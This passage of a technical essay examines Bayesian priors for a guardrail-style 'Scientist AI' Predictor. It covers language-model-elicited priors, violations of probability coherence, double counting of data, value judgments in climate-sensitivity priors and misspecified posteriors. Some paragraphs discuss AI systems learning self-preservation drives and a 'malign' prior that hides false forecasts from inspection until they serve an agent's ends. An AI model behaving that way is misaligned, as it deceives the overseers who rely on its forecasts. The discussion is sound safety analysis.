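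In earlier comparisons, priors from language models helped more when there was less data. On one task in *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024), they gave about a tenth of the error of an uninformative prior after five examples, but no advantage after 20. In *LLM-BI* (Huang, 2025), the posteriors from a language model's priors and from hand-written ones were nearly identical with 100 data points. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) compared priors from language models with those of human experts in psychology and neuroscience. The two sets of priors for correlations had little in common, and across the study the choice of language model made more difference than the choice of task.

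### From number games to statistical models

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) combines sampling with the probabilities a language model assigns to text to model how people learn. In its first test, people see a few numbers from a hidden concept, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judge which other numbers belong to it. A language model proposes up to 100 concepts in English and translates each into a program that lists its members between 1 and 100. Apart from a small allowance for noise, a concept with $|C|$ members gives each of them a probability of $1/|C|$. "Powers of two" has 7 members and "even numbers" has 50, so the four examples are $(50/7)^4$, or about 2,600, times as probable under "powers of two".

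By the same formula, "powers of two except 32" is favored over "powers of two" by 1.9 to 1, because it has only six members. The prior has to give such contrived concepts a low probability. Ellis tried using the probability of the concept's text under a small language model, which he describes as "highly sensitive to syntax", and a prior fitted to human judgments, which matched people's answers better. On 112 harder concepts about shapes, colors and sizes, his model explained 81% of the variation in human responses, and fitting the prior was critical to this result. However, a prior fitted to human judgments resembles people's expectations even where they are mistaken.

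Domke later extended the approach from simple concepts to full statistical models, where each statistical model's prior probability is how often the language model generates it. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes a different way to weight the candidate models, because the usual weights are suited to cases where at least one candidate is adequate.

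### Wording and popularity

Sensitivity to syntax is a general problem for text probability, because rewording a theory changes the probability of the text without changing the theory. Suppose theory A has one natural wording, with a probability of $2^{-40}$, and theory B has 1,000 wordings with a probability of $2^{-45}$ each. If the designer scores each theory by its most probable wording, A is 32 times as probable as B. If the designer adds up the probabilities of all the wordings, B is about 31 times as probable as A. Sampling also favors theories that the model can express in many ways, because they come up more often. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) points out that the sampling method remains mathematically correct in this case. It is open to question whether anyone should want the prior that the method implements.

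People also do not write things down in proportion to how often they are true. Newspapers report bridge collapses but ignore the thousands of bridges that stay up, so a model trained on news may well give "collapsed" more probability than "stood" after the words "the bridge". A false claim can have a high text probability because many people quote it to refute it.

Zou and Liu measured how wording affects the priors that language models give when asked. They kept the names of the features and shuffled the one-line descriptions among them. On 17 of 28 problems the prior hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the prior means before and after the shuffle. Where the names were meaningless, such as X1 to X8, the prior followed the wrong descriptions, and in the worst case the prediction error was 53% higher than under a standard prior.

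Evidence on popularity is less direct. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models 400 questions about population statistics. The models' estimates of percentages were more accurate than a constant guess of 50% in 89% of cases for personality traits, but in only 61% for a US health survey. The researchers concluded that models do better on commonly discussed topics. However, they measured the accuracy of stated estimates, and none of these studies isolates how much popularity adds to a theory's text probability.

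### Answers that do not form a probability distribution

A prior has to obey the axioms of probability, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports violations of this rule by Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with public weights. The violation was 0.293 when the test used the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, and 0.122 when the model wrote out a number.

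Much smaller violations can change a decision. Suppose a model gives 0.5% to "this action will cause harm" and 90% to "this action will cause no harm". The second answer implies a 10% chance of harm, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the action based on that answer but permit it based on the first. The designer could average the two estimates of harm, which gives 5.25% and blocks the action, or rescale the two answers to sum to 1, which gives 0.55% and permits it. The argument from a unique optimum needs a single distribution $P_0$, which answers like these do not provide until someone chooses how to reconcile them.

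Models break other probability rules at different rates. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports how often five models broke the rule that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. They did so in 0% to 10% of English test items. On questions where a probability should move steadily in one direction as a dose rises, the models' estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. For Gemini Flash 3, the rate of these reversals was 33% in English and 47% in Japanese.

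*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, which estimate a model's beliefs from its internal activity rather than from its answers. At best, 0.206% of the tested pairs of statements satisfied four coherence conditions at once. The test allowed an error of one part in a hundred million, so it shows that exact coherence is rare, not that the errors are large.

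Language models also do not reliably follow Bayes' rule when they receive new data. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that, without a reasoning step, models could not reliably compute even simple posteriors. In *BASIL* (2025), the size of such errors depended on how the researchers obtained the probabilities.

Models also report too little uncertainty. When Hobor and colleagues asked models for 95% intervals, the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning. More reasoning did not consistently improve this. Rescaling the intervals according to the errors on a set-aside 30% of the questions brought coverage close to 95% for most groups of intervals. This correction, too, depends on known answers.

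### Counting the same data twice

Suppose a language model has processed a report of 60 harmless trials and outputs a prior of Beta(1, 61), which is the posterior from a uniform prior after those trials. An analyst who updates this prior on the same 60 trials counts them twice and gets Beta(1, 121). The forecast probability of harm is then 1/122, or 0.82%, instead of the correct 1/62, or 1.6%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold permits an action that it should block.

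In *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, O'Hagan and Ročková (2025) assume that the AI system's training data differ from the user's data. This is reasonable for a hospital's unpublished records, but much harder to defend for a system like Scientist AI, whose dataset would presumably overlap with the published record that language models learn from.

Zou and Liu tested whether the benefit of such priors comes from memorized data. They collected 1,434 home sales that New York City recorded in May and June 2026, too late for any of their models to have seen them. With 20 observations, Gemini's prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8%, but the advantage disappeared by 100 observations. Memorized sales therefore cannot explain this gain, although the model may have learned from older sales how size and location affect prices. The test does not measure how overconfident an analysis becomes when the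 model has seen the data.

A designer can also count one model's opinion many times. In Zou and Liu's tests, the errors in the stated means were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across rewordings of the prompt, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. If the designer treats $K$ answers as independent, the variance of the combined prior falls in proportion to $1/K$ while the shared error stays the same. With 20 answers, the prior is about 4.5 times too narrow even if each answer's standard deviation was right. Much of the shared error arose because the models reported the effect of each feature on its own, but the regression needed its effect with the other features held fixed.

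Choi and O'Hagan's correction has a related problem because it uses the known diagnoses twice, first to adjust the prior and then as data. Their theorems assume a separate sample for each use. In their experiments, they instead drew a new random sample from the same patients for each correction, so that the posterior would reflect uncertainty about the correction.

### Views and aims in the training text

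Language models learn from advertising, advocacy and fiction as well as factual reports. If companies describe their products as safe more often than independent testers do, a model trained on both may give extra weight to the theory that a product is safe. This can happen without anyone intending it, though text planted for the purpose would have the same effect.

Zou and Liu warn that priors for housing prices or health can reflect historical discrimination, and that none of their checks would detect it. One check compares the prior with the data, so a prior with the same bias as the data would pass. They do not measure the effect, and the closest measurements are of less political biases. On the health survey, the median estimate in Hobor and colleagues' study was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%, so a prior built from those answers would make common conditions seem rare.

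Consulting models from several companies may not help much. Zou and Liu found that the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. They did not compare different companies' most capable models with each other, so the correlations between those models may differ.

Bengio and colleagues are more concerned about aims than opinions. They think a network trained to imitate human writing plausibly learns to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. This is one reason for the contextualization step.

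They therefore do not start the Predictor's training from a pretrained language model. The Predictor should learn what factual statements mean from contextualized records, and give uncertain answers where those records do not determine the meaning. But they add that experiments that start from a pretrained model and train it further with their objective and contextualized data could provide evidence about the approach's safety and accuracy.

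The starting point of training is distinct from the prior $P_0$ and would not matter if training reached the minimum. But the safety bound for imperfect Predictors depends, through $R_{\text{shell}}$, on how rare dangerous ones are before training. Starting from a language model would change the initial population of Predictors, so Bengio and colleagues would need a new argument that dangerous ones are rare. A successful experiment of this kind would therefore provide more evidence about the training objective than about the bound.

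### Learning the prior from people

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed to take the prior from human judgment. He was worried that a neural network trained in the usual way has an implicit prior, which depends on details of the training method and may extend past patterns to new questions in undesirable ways. Suppose $D$ is a large set of past questions $x$ with known answers $y$, and the aim is to answer new questions of a different kind. Nobody can read all of $D$, but a person can read a few pages of background assumptions, $Z$. The person judges how plausible $Z$ is and what it implies about one question at a time. A network $f$ learns to imitate the second kind of judgment, and a search looks for the $Z$ that maximizes

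$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z)$$

The first term is the person's log prior and the second is the log likelihood. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that the best $Z$ is then the most probable one under Bayes' rule, given the person's judgments. Christiano also wanted $Z$ to be able to express uncertainty, such as a range of values for how infectious a disease is. People would use the best $Z$ to answer a random sample of the new questions, and another network would imitate them on the rest. Generalizing from the old questions to the new ones would thus rely on human judgment.

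$Z$ might have to be as long as a library, with AI systems debating what it implies, to improve on what people can do unaided. Christiano compared the person who gets this help to the programming language of a universal prior, and $Z$ to the program. In this comparison, choosing a language corresponds to choosing the people and the assistance they receive.

He expected the search for $Z$ to be harder than ordinary training. About a year later, he thought $Z$ would have to look much like the weights of a neural network for the method to compete with ordinary training. People would find it hard to judge how plausible such a $Z$ is.

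Chantiel, a reader of the post, worried that a learned prior could be *malign*, meaning that it gives sensible forecasts until a false one would serve some agent's ends. The networks that learn the human prior begin with an implicit prior of their own, and if that prior is malign, it could make the learned one malign too. Inspection might not reveal this, since an agent with that much influence would also have a reason to make the learned prior look safe.

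Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, described how such a flaw could survive testing. Suppose a network learns from $N$ answers and then handles $10N$ more questions from the same pool. If each of its answers has a $1/(10N)$ chance of being catastrophic, it has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that random sampling guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need other remedies. The calculation does not show that training would produce such a network. Chantiel's argument depends on other writers' claim that the implicit prior of ordinary machine learning is probably malign.

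## Value judgments in priors on contested empirical questions

When people supply a prior, as in Christiano's proposal, some of them may have a stake in the answer. A manufacturer and a regulator can disagree about whether a chemical is toxic before anyone tests it. The manufacturer has more to fear from a safe chemical being judged toxic, and the regulator from a toxic one being judged safe. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can keep such concerns out of their conclusions. One proposal was that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. LawZero intends much the same role for the Scientist AI Predictor.

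### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting its probability

Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that value judgments are part of the scientific method. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

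The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (not Harold Jeffreys) drew the opposite conclusion from this argument. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician wants to inoculate children with it and a veterinarian wants to inoculate pet monkeys, so no single verdict on the batch suits both.

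Suppose using a bad batch is $C$ times as costly as discarding a good one. If the probability of live virus is $p$, using the batch has the lower expected cost when

$$p < \frac{1}{1+C}$$

With $C = 1{,}000$ for children the limit is about 0.1%, and with $C = 10$ for monkeys it is about 9%. A scientist who reports $p = 2\%$ therefore gives the physician enough information to discard the batch and the veterinarian enough to use it.

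Rudner had anticipated this argument. He held that a scientist who reports a probability of $p$ has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is $p$, and so still makes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. His answer is partly right for a Bayesian posterior, because $p$ follows by calculation once the prior, the model and the data are fixed. But Jeffrey conceded that his view presupposes a satisfactory theory of how to determine a hypothesis's probability from the evidence. Rudolf Carnap's theory needs a function to set these probabilities, which plays the role of a prior, and Jeffrey mentions in a footnote that Carnap called the choice of function a practical decision.

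### Values behind the probabilities

Later philosophers looked for value judgments in the steps that come before calculating a probability. In 2000 Heather Douglas discussed studies of dioxin, an industrial by-product, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks exposing people to a carcinogen. Any probability calculated from these studies depends on how many slides were counted as cancerous, so a toxicologist who reports only the probability still relies on somebody's decision about the borderline slides.

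Daniel Steel extended the argument to Bayesian statistics in 2015. An analyst has to accept some prior and some likelihood function as good enough to use, and Steel argued that this acceptance also carries inductive risk. Assigning probabilities to rival priors, as a follower of Jeffrey might, doesn't remove the need to accept one, because averaging over them produces another prior that the analyst has to accept.

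Values can also affect a probability when nobody is thinking about the consequences of error. Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg pointed out in 2010 that climate modelers had to decide what their models should predict well, and had often prioritized global temperature over rainfall. Wendy Parker objected in 2014 that many modeling choices reflect practical matters such as computing cost, and that reporting a coarse range instead of a precise probability reduces the influence of values. She and Winsberg argued in 2018 that values still influence the result when a model supplies the likelihoods in a Bayesian calculation, and that analysts often cannot correct for this.

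These arguments do not show that every arbitrary choice is a value judgment, since someone may choose the scale on which a prior is flat out of habit. But if she knows which way the choice will move the answer and who will be harmed if the answer is wrong, the choice is hard to defend as a mere technicality. Estimates of climate sensitivity are a well-documented case.

### Climate sensitivity

*Climate sensitivity*, $S$, is the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In the simplest model, doubling adds about $F = 3.7$ watts of heating per square meter, and Earth loses an extra $\lambda$ watts per square meter to space for each degree it warms. Warming stops when the two balance, so

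$$S = \frac{F}{\lambda}$$

A flat prior on the feedback parameter $\lambda$ gives the climate sensitivity $S$ a density proportional to $1/S^2$, so a sensitivity of 6°C gets a quarter of the density of 3°C. A flat prior on $S$ gives them the same density.

Suppose measurements put $\lambda$ at 2.3 with a standard error of 0.7, close to the values that Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory published in 2006. The likelihood is then

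$$L(S) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(3.7/S - 2.3)^2}{2 \times 0.7^2}\right)$$

As $S$ grows, $3.7/S$ approaches zero and the likelihood levels off at about 0.5% of its maximum, because the data do not quite rule out a $\lambda$ of zero. Under a flat prior on $S$ with no upper limit, the area beneath the tail is therefore infinite, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off.

| Prior | 95% upper bound on $S$ | Probability that $S$ exceeds 6°C |
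|---|---|---|
| Flat in $\lambda$, for positive $\lambda$ | 3.2°C | 0.8% |
| Flat in $S$ up to 10°C | 6.9°C | 7% |
| Flat in $S$ up to 20°C | 12.3°C | 14% |

Published estimates differed just as widely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used a flat prior on $S$ when it presented Forster and Gregory's result in its 2007 report. *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (Lewis, 2014) gives the resulting 95% upper bound as 14.2°C. With the original prior, which was nearly flat on feedback, the bound was about 3.5°C. The IPCC's 2013 report showed both versions.

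Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005) made the case for a flat prior on $S$ in *Constraining climate forecasts*. They compared a simple model with two unknowns, the sensitivity and the rate at which heat mixes into the ocean, against estimates of twentieth-century warming and ocean heat uptake. A flat prior on sensitivity gave a much higher upper bound than a flat prior on feedback. They proposed that the prior should be flat in whatever quantity the user wants to know. Someone asking about eventual warming would then start from a different prior than someone asking about warming over the next few decades, even if both had the same evidence.

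In a blog post, *comment on frame et al* (2006), the climate scientist James Annan agreed that plausible descriptions of ignorance can lead to very different results. But he and Julia Hargreaves rejected the flat prior on climate sensitivity. In a 2011 paper, presented in Curry's *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), they called its properties unacceptable, partly because the result depends on where the prior is cut off. A flat prior up to 20°C gives a 70% probability, before any data, that sensitivity exceeds 6°C. With priors they considered reasonable, the 95% upper bound was close to 4°C, which also greatly changed projections of economic losses.

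Lewis, who has argued for lower estimates of climate sensitivity, wanted to use Jeffreys' rule instead. He found that flat priors on sensitivity and ocean mixing raised the median by almost half and nearly tripled the 95% upper bound on the data that Frame and colleagues used. But the density of his own prior at a sensitivity of 5°C is less than a hundredth of its peak, and he expected most climate scientists to find it ridiculous as a statement of belief. He defends it as a way to let the data determine the result, which is also how supporters of reference priors defend theirs.

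More evidence eventually reduced the effect of the prior. In 2020 a group led by Steven Sherwood combined the physics of individual feedbacks, the historical record and evidence about ancient climates. With flat priors on the feedbacks, their 5–95% range for sensitivity was 2.3 to 4.7°C. A flat prior on sensitivity raised the upper end to 5.7°C, an increase of about a fifth. The same change had quadrupled the upper end in the IPCC's treatment of Forster and Gregory's data. According to *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse*, the strongest evidence against high values came from the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago. Using that evidence also requires judgment, because feedbacks may have been different in those climates.

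The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* attributes the narrower range to an unprecedented combination of lines of evidence, and notes that sensitivity estimates varied more among the newest climate models than among the previous generation. The report's writers compared what each line of evidence supported and combined the results by expert judgment, rather than computing the range as a posterior from one stated prior. This avoided a dispute over which prior to adopt, but it means that a critic cannot substitute another prior and recalculate the range. Research is still changing the estimates. For example, *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* uses satellite data on ice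 in clouds to lower one likely range from 2.6–4.0°C to 2.5–3.7°C.

### Where Jeffrey's reply works

Under Jeffrey's division of labor, the climate scientist would supply the probabilities and the planner would judge how bad each outcome would be. This works for Sherwood's evidence if the planner would make the same decision whether the prior gave an upper bound of 4.7 or 5.7°C. With only Forster and Gregory's data, a city planning for a 5% risk would get an upper bound of either 3.5 or 14.2°C, and the choice of prior would largely determine how much protection it built.

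A cautious scientist might prefer the flat prior on $S$ because underestimating warming would be worse than overestimating it. If the planner shares this concern and applies a strict safety margin to the scientist's probabilities, they have allowed for it twice, and neither can tell by how much. The margin belongs in the planner's decision, where others can see and dispute it. This is a good reason to keep the consequences of error out of the prior, and it makes Jeffrey's proposal still useful as a rule of conduct, although the rule does not determine which prior the scientist should use.

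The same holds for a Predictor behind a guardrail. Judgments about how bad harm would be belong in the guardrail's threshold, which its designers can publish and argue about. A prior that exaggerates or minimizes harm has the same effect as moving the threshold, just as the Beta(2, 99) prior gave the same forecast as doubling the penalty for missed harm. A trained network only approximates the posterior, so someone also has to judge when the approximation is close enough for a particular use. Jeffrey did not have to consider this decision, which depends on the stakes, as Rudner said.

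### What counts as an observation

Scientist AI's contextualization step requires someone to decide which statements to accept as fact. The Predictor's target conditions on any statement recorded as fact rather than as somebody's claim, so the statement has a posterior probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. Recording a statement as fact is therefore acceptance in Rudner's sense.

The line between a direct measurement and a claim is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although astronomers inferred it from many measurements. They also allow the pipeline's designers to assign a factual meaning to some scientific statements. A global average temperature is likewise calculated, because researchers must fill gaps between weather stations and adjust for changes in instruments.

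Even a correct measurement can be misused in an analysis. In the 2014 *Correction to: "Constraining climate forecasts"*, Frame and colleagues explained that they had treated a published figure for ocean warming as covering 39 years when it covered 44. They had also used a histogram of sampled values where the calculation needed a likelihood. Correcting both mistakes raised their upper bound under a flat prior from 11.6 to 14.5°C. If a dataset had recorded the misdated figure as fact, a perfect Bayesian would have treated the mistake as certain.

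A strict rule for factual records reduces this risk but leaves the Predictor with fewer fixed points for judging everyone's claims. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors and recommend data-quality checks, greater uncertainty and more abstention in safety-critical uses. Another option is a rule that Jeffrey later proposed for uncertain evidence. If an analyst gives a record $E$ only probability $q$ of being correct, the new probability of a hypothesis is

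$$P_{\text{new}}(h) = q\,P(h \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(h \mid \text{not } E)$$

Suppose an action has a 0.5% chance of causing harm if a sensor reading is correct and a 20% chance if it is not. Treating the reading as fact puts the risk of harm at 0.5%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold permits the action. Giving the reading a 95% probability of being correct raises the risk to about 1.5%, so the guardrail blocks the action. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities removes the need to treat the reading as fact, but somebody or something still has to supply the 95%.

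### Weighing the sources

Bengio and colleagues consider a philosophical objection to contextualization. Unlike with climate sensitivity, people disagree about whether some claims, such as moral statements, can be true or false, and the procedure might have to take sides on that question. Bengio and colleagues reply that it need not, because everyone can agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong", whatever they think about the status of the moral claim. Contextualization likewise turns "Red is the best color" into a record that someone said so. They add that the system is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth, and that their argument for accuracy covers only statements with determinate truth values.

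This answers the objection about pure value claims well, but disputed empirical questions raise a separate problem. Climate sensitivity, for example, has a definite value, yet everyone can agree on who published which estimate and still disagree about how much weight each estimate deserves. Bengio and colleagues want the system to weight sources by their reliability, using the source details in each record.

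Suppose a manufacturer publishes three reports that a chemical is safe, and an independent laboratory publishes one that it is harmful. The prior probability of harm is 50%. If each report is independently right 80% of the time, the laboratory's report multiplies the odds of harm by 4 and each of the manufacturer's divides them by 4. The odds of harm are then 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. If the manufacturer's reports all rest on one study, they count as one report, and the probability is 50%. If the manufacturer would have called the chemical safe even if it were harmful, its reports carry no information, and the probability is 80%.

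All three calculations use the same records. If direct measurements have settled many of a source's earlier claims, those results can help choose between the calculations. But such checks are often scarce on contested questions, and a laboratory that measures toxicity well may be poor at predicting economic costs. Much of the answer then depends on the prior on reliability and on shared errors. One designer may trust peer-reviewed journals most, while another discounts research by companies with a financial interest, and both can give reasons for their choices.

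Bengio and colleagues write that the system can assign probability to competing theories in proportion to how well they fit the direct evidence. Bayes' rule gives this result only when the theories have equal prior probabilities. In the climate example, the two analysts can agree on how well each sensitivity fits the measurements and still disagree about the chance of extreme warming.

### Publishing the prior and using more than one

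An obvious remedy is to publish the prior. For Scientist AI this would mean publishing the formula, the language in which it measures length, and the rules for sorting records. Few readers could work out from these what the prior implies about a particular dispute, so the designers should also publish the forecasts the system makes before it takes the evidence into account. Critics of the flat prior on climate sensitivity could object in plain terms once they had worked out that it gave a 70% probability to values above 6°C.

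Analysts can also separate the effect of the evidence from that of the prior. For two precise hypotheses, Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P_0(h_1)}{P_0(h_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)}$$

A reader who knows the likelihood ratio can supply her own prior odds. In the worked climate example, the measurements favor a sensitivity of 3°C over one of 6°C by about 5.6 to 1 under any prior. For hypotheses that cover a range of values, the ratio still depends partly on the prior, because the analyst has to average the likelihood over each range using the prior as weights. The ratio for "below 6°C" against "above 6°C" is about 8 to 1 if the flat prior on $S$ stops at 10°C and 14 to 1 if it stops at 20°C.

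Reporting results under several priors, as Sherwood's group did, shows whether the choice of prior matters. If the results agree, readers can set aside the dispute over priors for practical purposes. Otherwise, they can see which assumption they need to investigate. Each additional prior defines another training target for a Predictor, so designers would probably have to reserve this approach for high-stakes disputes.

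Opposed parties can also supply the priors themselves. Medical statisticians have long proposed analyzing a trial under both a skeptical and an enthusiastic prior, because a result that persuades the skeptic should persuade nearly everyone. For the engineer's automated action, a critic might start with Beta(2, 20) and the developer with Beta(1, 199), with both accepting a 1% limit on the forecast probability of harm.

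| Result of trials | Critic's forecast | Developer's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trials, no harm | 1.6% | 0.33% | they disagree |
| 200 trials, no harm | 0.90% | 0.25% | both permit |
| 200 trials, 2 harms | 1.8% | 0.75% | they disagree |
| 200 trials, 4 harms | 2.7% | 1.25% | both block |

The parties can calculate this table before the trials begin and agree on how many to run. They would then argue about the rate of harm, which can be tested, and separately about whether 1% is an acceptable limit. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in science generally, scientists and the public have to settle the trade-off between false alarms and missed effects through criticism and debate, and that prediction machines are ill-suited to this. Forecasts under each side's prior could still help by showing the participants where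 they differ, though a single forecast does little to support such a debate.

A party that wants to win can choose an extreme prior. With a Beta(20, 200) prior, for example, the critic would need more than 1,780 harmless trials before permitting the action. The organizers could require both parties to submit their priors before seeing the data, and score each prior on how well it would have predicted the record of similar past actions. A new kind of hazard may have no such record, so the organizers would have to decide for themselves which priors to admit.

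## What the posterior converges to when every hypothesis is false

Even a prior that all parties to a dispute agree on covers only the hypotheses they considered, and the truth may not be among them. For example, the engineer who considered only harm rates of 10% and 1% becomes certain of 1% when the true rate is 3%, so her forecast settles at a third of the true rate. She would become certain of 1% under any prior that gives both values some weight, and at any true rate below about 4%.

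### The closest false model

Let $A$ and $B$ be two models of the independent observations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, which come from the true distribution $P^*$. Bayes' rule gives the log posterior odds

$$\ln\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \ln\frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{A(x_i)}{B(x_i)}$$

By the law of large numbers, the average of the $n$ terms in the sum approaches its expected value under $P^*$. Writing $A/B$ as $(P^*/B)$ divided by $(P^*/A)$ turns this expected value into a difference of two KL divergences:

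$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\left[\ln\frac{A(x)}{B(x)}\right] = D(P^* \,\|\, B) - D(P^* \,\|\, A)$$

The log odds therefore grow roughly as $n$ times this difference, while the prior's contribution stays fixed. For the engineer, the divergences are 0.013 nats for the 1% hypothesis and 0.037 nats for the 10% hypothesis, so the 1% hypothesis gains about 0.023 nats per trial. The *KL projection* is the model in the hypothesis space with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. When the space contains the truth, the projection is the truth.

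Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to much larger hypothesis spaces and showed how fast the posterior concentrates. They require that the prior give enough probability to models almost as close to the truth as the closest one, and that the space not be too complex. The smallest divergence must also be finite, which it isn't if every model assigns zero probability to something that does happen.

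The projection can be a useful model. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's examples, an analyst estimates a curve from noisy measurements and wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Under their conditions, the posterior still converges to the right curve.

But the projection also depends on which situations the data cover. Suppose damage to a machine grows as the square of its load, but every hypothesis models it as a straight line with normal errors of a fixed size. The projection is then the least-squares line. If the data evenly cover all loads from zero to full, the line predicts 83% of the true damage at full load. If the data evenly cover only loads from zero to half, the line predicts 46%. If the hypothesis space had included the square law, the posterior would have converged to it with either dataset.

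### A model that understates harm tenfold

In the next example, an action succeeds, fails harmlessly or causes harm, and the hypothesis space contains two models.

| | Success | Harmless failure | Harm | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.014 nats |
| Model B | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.079 nats |

Each observation favors model A over model B by about 0.065 nats on average. From even prior odds, A is typically favored by about 700 to 1 after 100 observations and by more than 400,000 to 1 after 200. An analyst who started at 999 to 1 in favor of B would reach even odds after about 106 observations. The posterior probability of A approaches 1, even though A understates the probability of harm tenfold and B has it exactly right. A guardrail with a 0.5% threshold would then permit an action that causes harm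 1% of the time.

Each harm multiplies the odds of B by ten, which adds 2.3 nats of evidence for B. But harm occurs only once in 100 observations, and the other 99 add about 8.8 nats for A. Because log loss weights each outcome by how often it happens, the posterior would still favor A even if A understated the probability of harm by a factor of 7,000.

By that measure the Bayesian does well. The proof of the $\ln(1/w)$ limit on total error does not require $h^*$ to be true, so the limit also holds when we compare the Bayesian with the best false model. With even prior odds, the Bayesian's total log loss exceeds A's by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however long the sequence is.

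*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* notes that its convergence result extends to false models if the theories closest to the truth replace the true one. But its harm bound then covers the harm that the closest theory predicts, which is 0.1% here. A cautious rule that picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability helps only for a while, because it would switch from B to A after about 35 observations.

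### The stated uncertainty is wrong too

Even when the projection has the right harm rate, the posterior can be far too concentrated around that rate. Suppose the engineer's trials come in batches of ten. Three percent of batches are faulty, and a faulty batch causes harm in all ten trials, but the trials are independent under every hypothesis in her space.

After 1,000 batches, her posterior is centered close to 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. But if she repeated the study many times, her estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points, because she has 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, not 10,000. Her 95% intervals would contain the true rate only about 46% of the time. More batches would not improve this figure, since both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

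For a model with one unknown parameter, let $V$ be the average curvature of the log likelihood at the projection, with the sign changed so that it is positive, and let $G$ be the average of its squared slope. Both averages are per observation and under the true distribution. In large samples,

$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{1}{nV}, \qquad \text{variance of the estimate} \approx \frac{G}{nV^2}$$

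If the model is correct, $G = V$ and the two variances agree. In the batch example, where each batch counts as one observation, $G = 10V$. Statisticians call the variance on the right the *sandwich variance*, because with several parameters it becomes the matrix product $V^{-1}GV^{-1}$. Halbert White analyzed it in 1982 for estimates from misspecified models. In 2012, Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that the posterior still has the variance on the left. *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Moment Condition Models* (2016) says the resulting intervals are correctly centered but do not necessarily have the correct width. *Variational bagging* (2025) concludes that, even in large samples, one cannot in general expect them to contain the best parameter value as often as they should.

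*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) points out that the error can go in either direction. If something had kept the number of harms nearly equal across batches, the engineer's intervals would have been too wide.

An analyst can replace the posterior variance with the sandwich variance. According to *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022), this is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of the projection can have when the true model is unknown. But it measures uncertainty about the projection, which may not be what the analyst wants to estimate. In the example with models A and B, a perfectly calibrated interval for the projection would still contain the wrong harm rate.

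### When the posterior does not reach the closest model

The posterior can converge slowly to the projection even when the space is very small. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a space that contains only the values 20% and 80%. The projection is 80%. After 50 tosses, a posterior that started from an even prior fails to favor 80% in about one in ten samples. If the true value were 80%, it would fail in fewer than one in 10,000.

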